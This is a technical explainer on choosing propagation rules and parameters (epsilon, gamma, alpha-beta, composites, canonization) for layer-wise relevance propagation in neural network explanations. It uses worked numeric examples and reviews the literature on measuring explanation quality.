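# Choosing Parameters for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Without an Agreed Measure of Explanation Quality

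## What LRP computes and why tuning it needs an outside measure

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. If a network classifies a photograph as a rooster, LRP starts from the network's score for "rooster" and works backward through the layers until it has divided that score among the pixels. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and researchers have since applied it to text, brain scans and systems that answer questions about pictures. LRP is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a trained network's outputs without changing the network.

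LRP assigns each pixel and each intermediate neuron a share of the score, called its relevance. The relevance scores of all the pixels make up a heatmap, usually drawn as a coloured image. Before computing a heatmap, the user has to choose a propagation rule for each layer (the formula that divides relevance there) and, for some rules, numerical values such as epsilon and gamma. Different choices can produce very different heatmaps of the same prediction, and researchers have not agreed on a measure for deciding which is best.

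### The forward pass and the backward pass

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes the values (activations) of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In most LRP work, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The lowest layer receives the pixel values. The top layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, whose value is the output score for that class. Training sets the weights. VGG-16, an image classifier and the standard example in LRP research, has 16 layers and about 138 million weights.

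A model with a single linear layer is easy to explain. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) defines the contribution of feature *i* as its term in the sum, $w_i x_i$, the weight times the input. The contributions add up to the score (apart from the bias), they depend on the particular input, and their sign shows whether a feature counted for or against the class. Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, uses only the weight $w_i$, which measures how the score would respond to a change in the feature. The weight is the same for every input, even when the feature is absent.

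A deep network is not one sum but a long stack of sums with ReLUs in between, and attempts to approximate the whole stack by a single linear function tend to give noisy results. LRP applies the linear recipe locally instead, to one layer at a time. It first runs the network forward and stores all the activations. It then sets the relevance of one output neuron to that neuron's score, normally the score of the predicted class, though a user who wants to know what counted towards some other class can start there. From then on, every neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it. In the basic rule, LRP-0, it does so in proportion to what each of them contributed:

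$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} \, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron *j* in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from *j* to neuron *k* in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance *k* has received. The fraction is *j*'s share of the total input to *k*. The outer sum adds up the relevance *j* receives from all the neurons in the layer above. A neuron receives relevance only if it has both a nonzero activation and a nonzero weight, so a feature that is in the image but the network doesn't use gets none.

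A small example shows how LRP-0 works. The network has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The first hidden neuron adds the inputs and gets 3. The second computes $2x_1 - 0.5x_2$ and gets 1. The output neuron multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, so the score is 6 − 1 = 5. LRP-0 therefore gives the first hidden neuron a relevance of 6 and the second a relevance of −1. It then divides each neuron's relevance between the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The inputs contributed 1 and 2 to the first neuron, so its 6 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. They contributed 2 and −1 to the second, so its −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 5.

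The two relevances add up to the score, and this is no accident. The shares in the LRP-0 fraction sum to one for each upper neuron, so each neuron passes on exactly what it received, and the total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the explained output. This property is conservation. In practice it holds only approximately. When neurons have biases, the bias enters the denominator as one more contributor and takes a share that never reaches the pixels. Some rules also lose relevance on purpose: LRP-epsilon adds a small term to the denominator, which absorbs relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradict one another.

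### Why the usual way of tuning does not apply

Someone who builds a classifier also has to choose settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. They train the model under several settings, measure its accuracy on labelled images not used in training, and keep the setting that scores highest. This works only if the setting affects the predictions and somebody knows the correct predictions.

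LRP's parameters enter only the backward pass, after the network has already produced its score. Changing gamma from 0 to 1,000 leaves every weight, activation and prediction the same. Accuracy is therefore identical for every value of gamma and cannot be used to choose one.

The second requirement would call for a label that gives the correct relevance of each pixel, and normally no such label exists. People can label what an image shows and even draw an outline around the rooster, but the outline records where the rooster is, which may or may not be where the network got its evidence. Boehle ran into this in a doctoral thesis on explaining image classifiers. He used a popular attribution method on a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and the resulting heatmaps correlated with known biomarkers of the disease. That is encouraging, but as he notes, nobody knows for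 certain which patterns in the scans the network was using. A heatmap that matches the medical literature could be an accurate report of a network that learned the biomarkers, or an inaccurate report of one that learned something else. (His response was to construct cases in which he controlled which regions the network could not have used, so that some errors of an explanation become provable.)

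Part of the difficulty is more fundamental than missing data. Samek and colleagues say the field still lacks a commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation and of the axioms it must satisfy. They mention the function $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, in which, near the origin, the two inputs matter only jointly. A person can split the product equally between them, but nothing in the function requires that split.

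Anyone can check conservation without labels, but it is far too weak a test for choosing LRP's parameters. In the small network above, we can keep LRP-0 for the output neuron and change only the rule for the layer below, using one of three candidates: LRP-gamma, which favours positive contributions; LRP-alpha-beta, which weights positive and negative contributions separately; or the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever they contributed.

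| Rule in the lower layer | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-gamma, gamma = 1 | 0.67 | 4.33 | 5 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, alpha = 1, beta = 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

All four rows conserve the score exactly, but $x_1$ is irrelevant in the first and accounts for half of the output in the last. The flat rule has legitimate uses, such as lowering the resolution of a heatmap, but it divides relevance without using the layer's weights or activations and still passes a conservation test. LRP-epsilon would fail a strict conservation test, even though many practitioners prefer it to LRP-0 for some layers because it removes noise.

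So the user has to look outside the backward pass, for instance by changing an input and watching the score. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 4, which agrees with the relevance of 1 in the third row. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 does not change the score, which agrees with the 0 in the first row. Both tests are sensible, but they disagree because only setting $x_1$ to zero switches off the second hidden neuron. Choosing an outside measure therefore means taking a position on what relevance should mean.

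### Faithfulness and understandability

Most proposals for judging explanations come from a demand for either fidelity or understandability. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) takes both from a list that William Swartout and Johanna Moore drew up in 1993 for expert systems, the rule-based programs of the time. The other three items on the list are sufficiency (the explanation contains enough information), low construction overhead and efficiency. The last two concern the effort and computation needed to produce explanations, and they matter little when choosing between LRP rules, which all take about one backward pass.

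Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses to produce its output. Samek and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement and consider an explanation useless if it does not highlight the features the model used. They also reason that if an explanation is faithful, disturbing the features with high relevance should damage the prediction. Tests of this kind are the most common way to measure faithfulness.

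Understandability is how well a person can take in an explanation and use it correctly. It depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and it can conflict with faithfulness. For example, VGG-16 performs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image, and a complete list of them would be faithful but too long to help anyone. A heatmap that marked the same spot in the middle of every photograph would be very easy to read but unrelated to the network. It would fail the "use it correctly" part of the definition, because a reader who took it at face value would draw wrong conclusions about the model.

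Neither property is the same as the model's accuracy. When a network classifies a cat as a dog, the error results from its weights and activations, and a faithful heatmap of the "dog" score explains the error well by showing which pixels contributed to it. A user can also get a bad explanation of a correct prediction by choosing a poor rule for an excellent classifier.

Agreement with human expectation is the harder one to keep separate, because a heatmap that highlights the expected object feels right. Samek and colleagues recount the standard counterexample, a competition-winning model that recognised images of horses by a copyright tag. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but got the answers from the questioner's body language. These models perform well on the usual accuracy tests but fail once the cue is gone, and finding them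 early is one of the main practical reasons for computing heatmaps.

Suppose a developer chooses gamma for this model by looking at the heatmaps. One setting puts most of the relevance on the tag in the corner of the picture and little on the animal, while another spreads it over the horse's body. The first heatmap is the faithful one, because the model does use the tag. It is also easy to understand, since anyone can see a bright patch on a line of text. But it is unexpected, so the developer may take it for a failure of the explanation method and choose the second setting, which hides the evidence of the defect. Choosing parameters by how sensible the heatmaps look therefore does the most harm when the model is wrong in a way its developer has not guessed.

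### The two criteria in the 2019 overview chapter

The best-known advice on choosing LRP rules comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*, a 2019 book chapter by Grégoire Montavon, Alexander Binder, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller. A 2019 tutorial from TU Berlin shows how to implement the method as the chapter describes it, first on a small network for handwritten digits and then on VGG-16.

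Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best LRP parameters would require a measure of explanation quality, and that how to assess quality was still a matter of research. They instead use two generally accepted criteria, fidelity and understandability, which they apply to several heatmaps of one photograph, each explaining VGG-16's score for the class "castle".

With LRP-0 in every layer, the heatmap shows scattered fine detail that is not concentrated on the castle, and Montavon and colleagues judge it neither faithful nor understandable. Bermúdez Schettino, whose thesis Montavon supervised, shows the same castle image and notes that multiplying each pixel by the gradient of the score, a much simpler technique, gives an equivalent heatmap. In his version, changing the rule for the pixel layer alone removes much of the noise. With LRP-epsilon throughout, Montavon and colleagues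 find a few features that belong to the castle, which they consider faithful but too sparse to read easily. With LRP-gamma throughout, the heatmap is denser and easier to understand, but they call it unfaithful because it also marks a lamp post. They prefer a composite, which uses different rules in different layers and highlights the castle fully while leaving out the rest.

These verdicts show that the two criteria can favor different heatmaps, and they gave practitioners a usable starting point. They are weak evidence about faithfulness, however, because they rest on visual inspection of one image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer can judge fidelity by eye only if the network has solved the task with the correct visual features and ignores distractions. That assumption fails in the case of the copyright tag, and the verdicts on the castle image depend heavily on it too.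 If VGG-16 had learned that lamp posts tend to stand near castles, the heatmap with the lamp post would be the most faithful, and a viewer could not tell this from the picture. Covering the lamp post and recording the score would provide some evidence.

Three years later, Bermúdez Schettino still described the evidence for LRP rules as mostly qualitative, and gave that as his reason for comparing the rules quantitatively. Measures were no longer scarce by then. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes a "good" explanation as only vaguely defined and notes that researchers have proposed many metrics for it, some of which contradict one another.

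## What epsilon, gamma and per-layer rules do to an explanation

Most LRP rules are small modifications of LRP-0, and a network with three inputs is enough to show what each modification does. All three inputs equal 1, and there are two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - 3x_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 + 0.5x_3) = 2.5$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2 = 3.5$. The output layer uses LRP-0, which gives $h_1$ a relevance of 1 and $h_2$ a relevance of 2.5. Only the rule for the input layer changes.

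With LRP-0 there as well, $h_1$ divides its relevance of 1 in proportion to the contributions 4 and −3. These sum to 1, so $x_1$ receives 4 and $x_2$ receives −3. The other neuron divides its relevance of 2.5 into 2 for $x_2$ and 0.5 for $x_3$. The inputs receive (4, −1, 0.5) in total, which sums to 3.5.

$x_1$ has more relevance than the whole output because $h_1$ is a small difference between two larger numbers, and LRP-0 passes both down at full size. Bermúdez Schettino pointed out the match between LRP-0 and gradient times input for the castle image, and Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that it holds for any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. The gradient here is (4, −1, 0.5). In a deep network the gradient varies a lot from one input to the next, which makes LRP-0 heatmaps noisy. The other rules are mostly ways of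 reducing this noise.

### LRP-gamma

LRP-gamma enlarges the positive weights before dividing the relevance:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a positive weight counts $1 + \gamma$ times and a negative weight counts once. With gamma = 1, the contributions to $h_1$ become 8 and −3, which sum to 5. The neuron therefore passes 8/5 = 1.6 to $x_1$ and −3/5 = −0.6 to $x_2$. Both contributions to $h_2$ are positive, so both double and their shares stay at 2 and 0.5. The result is (1.6, 1.4, 0.5). For any gamma,

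$$R_1 = \frac{4(1+\gamma)}{1+4\gamma}, \qquad R_2 = 2 - \frac{3}{1+4\gamma}, \qquad R_3 = 0.5$$

Setting gamma to 0 returns LRP-0. As gamma goes to infinity, the −3 stops mattering and only the positive contributions remain.

| Gamma | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Order of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
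| 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie |
| Infinity | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |

So the ranking changes twice, at 0.25 and at 1.25. The second input starts as evidence against the output and ends as the most important input. Each of the three orders would produce a different curve in a pixel-flipping test.

Gamma changes only how relevance passes through neurons that receive both positive and negative contributions, so it makes no difference to $h_2$. Its effect also levels off. Raising gamma from 0 to 1 lowers the relevance of $x_1$ by 2.4, and raising it further lowers it by at most another 0.6. In this network, a user who compared gamma values of 10, 100 and 1,000 would see almost the same heatmap three times, because most of the change happens below 2.

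### LRP-epsilon

LRP-epsilon leaves the contributions alone and adds a term to the denominator. With $z_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik}$ for the total input to neuron *k*,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

Some papers leave out the sign, which is there to push the denominator away from zero when $z_k$ is negative. An active ReLU neuron has a positive $z_k$, so the two versions usually agree in the hidden layers, but they can differ at the output, where a class score may be negative.

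With epsilon = 1, the denominator for $h_1$ grows from 1 to 2, so the neuron passes on 2 and −1.5. The denominator for $h_2$ grows from 2.5 to 3.5, so it passes on about 1.43 and 0.36. The heatmap is about (2, −0.07, 0.36). It sums to 2.29, so epsilon has absorbed 1.21 of the original 3.5.

Each neuron keeps the fraction $z_k/(z_k+\epsilon)$ of its relevance, which is one half for $h_1$ and about 71% for $h_2$. The first neuron loses a larger share because its large inputs nearly cancel. In a large network, many neurons lose most of their relevance this way, and Samek and colleagues describe the result as a sparser heatmap.

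Epsilon shrinks all the shares within a neuron by the same factor, so it can change the balance between neurons but cannot turn a negative share positive, as changing the rule can. In the small network, the ranking stays the same until epsilon reaches 5, where $x_2$ draws level with $x_3$. By then the rule has absorbed 2.5 of the 3.5 units of relevance. If the user applied epsilon to the output layer instead, it would multiply the whole heatmap by a constant and leave the ranking unchanged.

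Published values of epsilon are hard to transfer between models because their effect depends on the typical size of a neuron's total input, $z_k$. An epsilon of 1 absorbs about 1% of a neuron's relevance when its total input is 100, but two thirds when its total input is 0.5. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images of tissue, used epsilon = 1 in the classification layer, while Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in the language part of a model that answers questions about pictures. Gamma does not have this problem because it multiplies the weights, so its effect does not depend on their scale.

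### LRP-alpha-beta

The alpha-beta rule goes back, like LRP-epsilon, to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It divides relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative ones separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

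The superscripts denote the positive or negative part of each contribution. Some papers write a plus sign before beta and require alpha + beta = 1, so the setting written here as alpha = 2, beta = 1 is alpha = 2, beta = −1 in those papers. Copying a setting without checking the formula can therefore give beta the wrong sign. The common choice alpha = 1, beta = 0 is the same in both notations. It ignores negative contributions and matches LRP-gamma with infinite gamma, so it gives (1, 2, 0.5).

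With alpha = 2 and beta = 1, $h_1$ sends 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The sizes of the contributions no longer affect the split, because each is the only one of its sign. If the weight of $x_2$ were −0.1 instead of −3, $x_2$ would still receive minus the neuron's entire relevance.

The second neuron, $h_2$, has no negative contributions, so its beta fraction is zero divided by zero. An implementation that treats the fraction as zero passes on 4 and 1, twice what $h_2$ received in total, and the heatmap sums to 6 instead of 3.5. With beta above zero, the rule conserves relevance only where a neuron has contributions of both signs.

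### Rules for the input layer

Activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative, but pixel values often are, because many networks shift them before use. LRP-gamma relies on the sign of the weight to tell whether a contribution is positive, which works only for non-negative activations. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proposed two rules for the first layer. The $w^2$-rule divides relevance by squared weights:

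$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_i w_{ik}^2}\, R_k$$

The $z^B$-rule also uses the lowest and highest values $l_j$ and $u_j$ that a pixel can take, with $l_j \le 0 \le u_j$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - u_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i \left(a_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - u_i w_{ik}^-\right)}\, R_k$$

In the small network, the $w^2$-rule gives about (0.64, 2.71, 0.15). It does not use the pixel values in this layer, so even a pixel with the value zero can receive relevance. This makes more sense if zero stands for mid-grey.

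If inputs can range from 0 to 2, the $z^B$-rule gives about (0.57, 2.43, 0.5). The second input gets positive relevance from $h_1$ despite its negative weight, because its value of 1 is below the maximum of 2, which would have switched $h_1$ off.

Montavon and colleagues compared the $w^2$-rule and the $z^B$-rule on a network with 400 hidden neurons, which they trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules conserved the score and produced blurred heatmaps. The heatmaps from the $z^B$-rule covered the digits well, while those from the $w^2$-rule did not line up exactly with them. They judged alignment by eye, and a network with a single hidden layer is an easy test.

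### The number of possible settings

A user can choose a different gamma for every layer, so *k* candidate values and *L* layers give $k^L$ settings. Four values of gamma for each of the 16 layers of VGG-16 give $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion settings. Samek and colleagues report that a fast implementation computes hundreds of heatmaps a second. At 500 a second, trying every setting on one photograph would take about 99 days, and a sensible comparison needs many photographs. Adding epsilon or a choice between rule families increases *k*.

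Some of these settings produce the same explanation. In the small network, gamma has no effect in the output layer, where both contributions are positive. Finding such layers in a large network takes some computation. The usual shortcut is to give neighbouring layers the same rule. With three groups of layers and four values, this leaves only 64 settings, but it assumes that layers in the same group need the same rule.

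### Deriving the rules from reference points

Ideally, theory would determine which values are correct. The main attempt at such a theory is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2015 to replace rules that researchers had chosen largely by heuristics.

It starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point. To first order, the function's value equals its value at the reference point plus, for each feature, the slope times the feature's distance from that point. If the function is zero at the reference point (a root point), the feature terms add up to the function's value, and each can serve as a relevance score. The ideal root point for a picture of a building would be the same picture with only the building removed.

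Finding such a point for an entire deep network is slow and sometimes impossible, and the slopes are noisy. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately. While $h_1$ is active, its slopes are 4 and −3, so a reference point $(\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2)$ gives relevance $4(1-\tilde{x}_1)$ to the first input and $-3(1-\tilde{x}_2)$ to the second. Any point at which $4\tilde{x}_1 = 3\tilde{x}_2$ is a root. Each of the rules corresponds to a different reference point:

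| Rule | Reference point for $h_1$ | Relevance $h_1$ sends to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 4 and −3 | 1.41 |
| LRP-epsilon, epsilon = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 and −1.5 | 0.71 |
| LRP-gamma, gamma = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 and −0.6 | 0.45 |
| LRP-gamma, infinite gamma | (0.75, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.25 |
| $w^2$-rule | (0.84, 1.12) | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.20 |

The neuron still has the value 0.5 at the point for LRP-epsilon, so that point is not a root. Epsilon absorbs exactly this much relevance from the neuron.

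Montavon and colleagues choose among roots mainly according to which inputs are possible. If inputs can be any real number, they take the nearest root, which yields the $w^2$-rule. In the example, that root raises $x_2$ to 1.12, which is impossible if pixel values cannot exceed 1. When inputs are restricted, they search only along a line of permitted values. For pixels with known limits, this search yields the $z^B$-rule. For ReLU activations, it leaves features with negative weights unchanged and lowers those with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero, which yields the rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.

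Samek and colleagues use the same picture to explain why some rules work better than others. The reference point for LRP-0 is the origin, which is far from the actual data and therefore likely brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. Epsilon and gamma move the reference point closer to the data. The last column of the table is consistent with this argument, but it also shows that the argument only supports moving away from LRP-0 and can't determine how far to go. If closer were always better, the best gamma for $h_1$ would be infinite, and so would the best epsilon, since its reference point approaches the input as the rule absorbs all the relevance.

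### The objection that the reference points are arbitrary

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory cannot justify any particular rule because it barely restricts the choice of root points. They contrast it with Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit that follows uniquely from four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable axioms. Montavon and colleagues required heatmaps to be conservative and never negative in their 2015 paper, but they pointed out that a heatmap with all the relevance on the first pixel satisfies both conditions.

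The mathematical part of the critique concerns repeating the expansion layer after layer. A ReLU network is made up of linear regions, sets of neighbouring inputs on which it behaves as a single linear function. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay the same for all nearby inputs, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. This is close to the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the relevance formula also contains the rate at which they move. The user is free to choose this rate, and a suitable choice can justify any heatmap.

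They also checked whether the root points lie in the same linear region as the input, as an exact expansion requires. They took a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and compared the gradients at 1,000 random inputs with those at the corresponding root points. Two points in the same region must have the same gradient, but matching gradients don't prove that they share a region. Every rule failed this test for some inputs. With gamma = 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases. In 13.85% of cases the network had the same output at the root point as at the input, so the difference between the two points could hardly explain the output.

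Sixt and Landgraf used an untrained network and defend this by arguing that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is fair for the general claim, but the result does not show how wrong the heatmaps of a trained classifier are.

An earlier argument by Samek and colleagues bears on this critique. They approximate the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a constant. A neuron of this form has only two linear pieces, active and inactive, so any reference point on the active side makes the expansion exact, whatever the rest of the network does. The "constant" actually depends on the input, but they argue that summing over many neurons dilutes the dependence. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no such constant can hold for all inputs, and that it is plausible locally only if the reference point stays in the same linear region. The dispute is therefore about how good the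 approximation is in trained networks, which neither a qualitative argument about dilution nor an experiment with random weights settles.

For the choice of parameters, however, the objection holds even if the approximation is perfect. The table above needed no approximation, because $h_1$ acts directly on the inputs and has exactly the required form, yet there was still a root for every value of gamma. Knowing the permitted range of inputs narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. The theory's early recommendation also had a problem. The 2015 paper used the rule with alpha = 1 and beta = 0 in all the higher layers, and researchers later found that this can produce heatmaps that hardly change when the user asks about a different class.

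Deep Taylor decomposition helps show what a rule assumes, but it does not determine which rule to use, and the supporters of LRP do not really claim otherwise in their practical advice. Samek and colleagues suggest that anyone with an objective measure of explanation quality should try various combinations of rules and parameters and select the best. More generally, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and they class LRP's way of distributing relevance as one of the modelling choices a study should report with its heatmaps.

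### Canonization

Before applying any rule, a practitioner also has to choose how to write the network down, since two networks can compute the same function with different layers. Sarpong and Commey define implementation invariance as the property that such networks receive identical explanations. Methods that use only the overall gradient have this property, but most LRP rules do not, because they divide relevance at every intermediate step.

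The small network shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a programmer adds two neurons, $u = 4x_1 + 12x_2$ and $v = 15x_2$, and computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$. Since $u - v = 4x_1 - 3x_2$, the network still computes the same function. LRP-0 still gives (4, −1, 0.5). With infinite gamma, however, $u$ receives all the relevance of $h_1$ because its contribution is the only positive one. It splits this relevance 4 to 12, giving 0.25 to the first input and 0.75 to the second. Adding the relevance from $h_2$ gives (0.25, 2.75, 0.5), compared with (1, 2, 0.5) for the original version, so the first input drops from second place to last.

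Programmers rarely add neurons like these by hand, but modern networks contain something similar. Batch normalization is a layer that rescales and shifts activations to make training more stable. Once training is over, its scale and shift are fixed, so it is one more linear step next to an existing linear layer. Canonization removes such steps by merging them without changing the function. Suppose a linear layer computes $wx + c$, and batch normalization then subtracts a stored mean $\mu$, divides by a stored spread $s$, multiplies by $g$ and adds $b$. A single linear layer can do all of this with

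$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{s}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{s}\,(c-\mu) + b$$

The user computes these numbers once and then applies LRP to the merged network. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* covers several common designs. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet models place batch normalization directly after a linear layer, so the formula above is enough. DenseNet models put a ReLU between the normalization and the next linear layer, so the method first swaps the normalization and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with a version that has a shifted threshold, and then merges the normalization into the linear layer. When normalization comes before a padded convolution, the merged bias differs near the edges of the image, so a standard convolutional layer cannot represent it.

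In the small example, merging $u$ and $v$ into $h_1$ restores the weights 4 and −3 and with them the original heatmap. But merging linear layers does not make LRP implementation invariant in general. If the inputs are pixel values that are never negative, $u$ and $v$ are never negative either, and the programmer could put a ReLU after each of them without changing any output. The merging formula would no longer apply, and the two versions would keep their different heatmaps. A user who wants only the function explained will see this as an error, while one who wants the steps of the computation explained may expect different steps to have different explanations. In either case, a value of gamma that worked well on one version of a network may not suit another, so a user who reports the value should also report whether the network was in its canonized form.

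## The default rule combinations and the evidence behind them

Most LRP users copy a composite from an earlier paper or take one that their software offers, without tuning any parameters. For image classifiers, nearly all of these composites use LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the layers near the output, LRP-epsilon or LRP-gamma in the middle layers, LRP-gamma or LRP-alpha-beta in the lower layers, and a separate rule for the pixels.

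The lower 13 layers of VGG-16 are convolutional, so each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. In the top three, which are fully connected, each neuron receives input from the whole layer below.

### Why different layers get different rules

The 2019 overview chapter by Montavon and colleagues explains its choice of rule for each part of the network. The layers just below the output have about 4,000 neurons for 1,000 classes, or roughly four per class, so a single neuron probably helps to recognise several classes. The chapter recommends LRP-0 for these layers because this rule stays close to the function the network computes.

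To see what can go wrong with another rule, suppose three neurons below the output respond to fur, a dog's snout and a cat's ears, with activations of 4, 3 and 2. The dog score is fur plus snout minus ears, or 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. The cat score is fur plus ears minus snout, or 4 + 2 − 3 = 3.

| Rule | Class explained | Fur | Snout | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Dog | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| LRP-0 | Cat | 4 | −3 | 2 |
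| LRP-alpha-beta, alpha = 1 | Dog | 2.86 | 2.14 | 0 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, alpha = 1 | Cat | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With LRP-0, the snout is strong evidence for the dog class and against the cat class. With alpha = 1, the negative evidence disappears, and the fur gets more than half of the relevance for both classes. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in networks that use LRP-alpha-beta in every layer.

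They also warn that LRP-alpha-beta assumes positive neuron values, while a class score can be negative. If two inputs contribute 3 and −5 to a score of −2, LRP-0 assigns them 3 and −5. LRP-alpha-beta with alpha = 1 assigns the whole −2 to the input that contributed 3, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it.

According to the overview chapter, neurons in the middle layers are more specialised, but the long stack of layers adds spurious variation, which LRP-epsilon filters out. In the lower layers, LRP-gamma spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of picking out single pixels. The argument for it is that people find the result easier to understand, not that it is more faithful to the model.

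Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a simpler composite as the common practice of the time. It uses LRP-0, or LRP-epsilon with a very small epsilon, in the fully connected layers and LRP-alpha-beta, usually with alpha = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers. They argue that LRP-alpha-beta suits convolutional layers because it avoids the gradient noise of LRP-0.

At the input, the composite uses the flat rule or the $z^B$-rule. The flat rule does not use the pixel values, so shifting them does not change how it divides relevance. Users can extend the flat rule to the lowest few layers to get a coarser heatmap. In a fully connected layer, however, it would give every neuron in the layer below the same share of relevance and erase all information about location.

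### Presets in current software

Zennit, a Python library for LRP, includes five ready-made LRP composites for convolutional networks. In version 0.5.0 they have these default values:

| Preset | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | alpha = 1, beta = 0 | alpha = 1, beta = 0 | epsilon = 0.000001 |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Flat | alpha = 1, beta = 0 | epsilon = 0.000001 |
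| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | alpha = 2, beta = 1 | alpha = 2, beta = 1 | epsilon = 0.000001 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Flat | alpha = 2, beta = 1 | epsilon = 0.000001 |
| EpsilonGammaBox | $z^B$ | gamma = 0.25 | epsilon = 0.000001 |

An epsilon this small does little more than prevent division by zero. In the three-input network of the previous section, epsilon = 1 absorbed half of the relevance of $h_1$, while epsilon = 0.000001 would absorb about a millionth. These presets therefore effectively use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. In the middle layers of VGG-16, by contrast, the TU Berlin tutorial sets epsilon to a quarter of the typical size (the root mean square) of the layer's total inputs. Two papers can therefore both report "LRP-epsilon" when only one used an epsilon large enough to filter the relevance.

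Zennit assigns these rules by layer type, whereas the overview chapter assigns them by depth. EpsilonGammaBox therefore has no separate rule for the middle layers and uses the same gamma from the second convolutional layer to the last. ResNet-50, a common classifier, has only one fully connected layer, so LRP-epsilon applies to that layer and LRP-gamma to nearly all the others.

The presets also leave some decisions to the user. EpsilonGammaBox needs the lowest and highest possible pixel values, and no preset canonizes the network unless the user adds that step.

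### The first quantitative test

These defaults came from looking at heatmaps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that best practice had emerged tacitly, from "humanly observed evidence alone". They set out to measure for the first time whether composites improve on a single rule.

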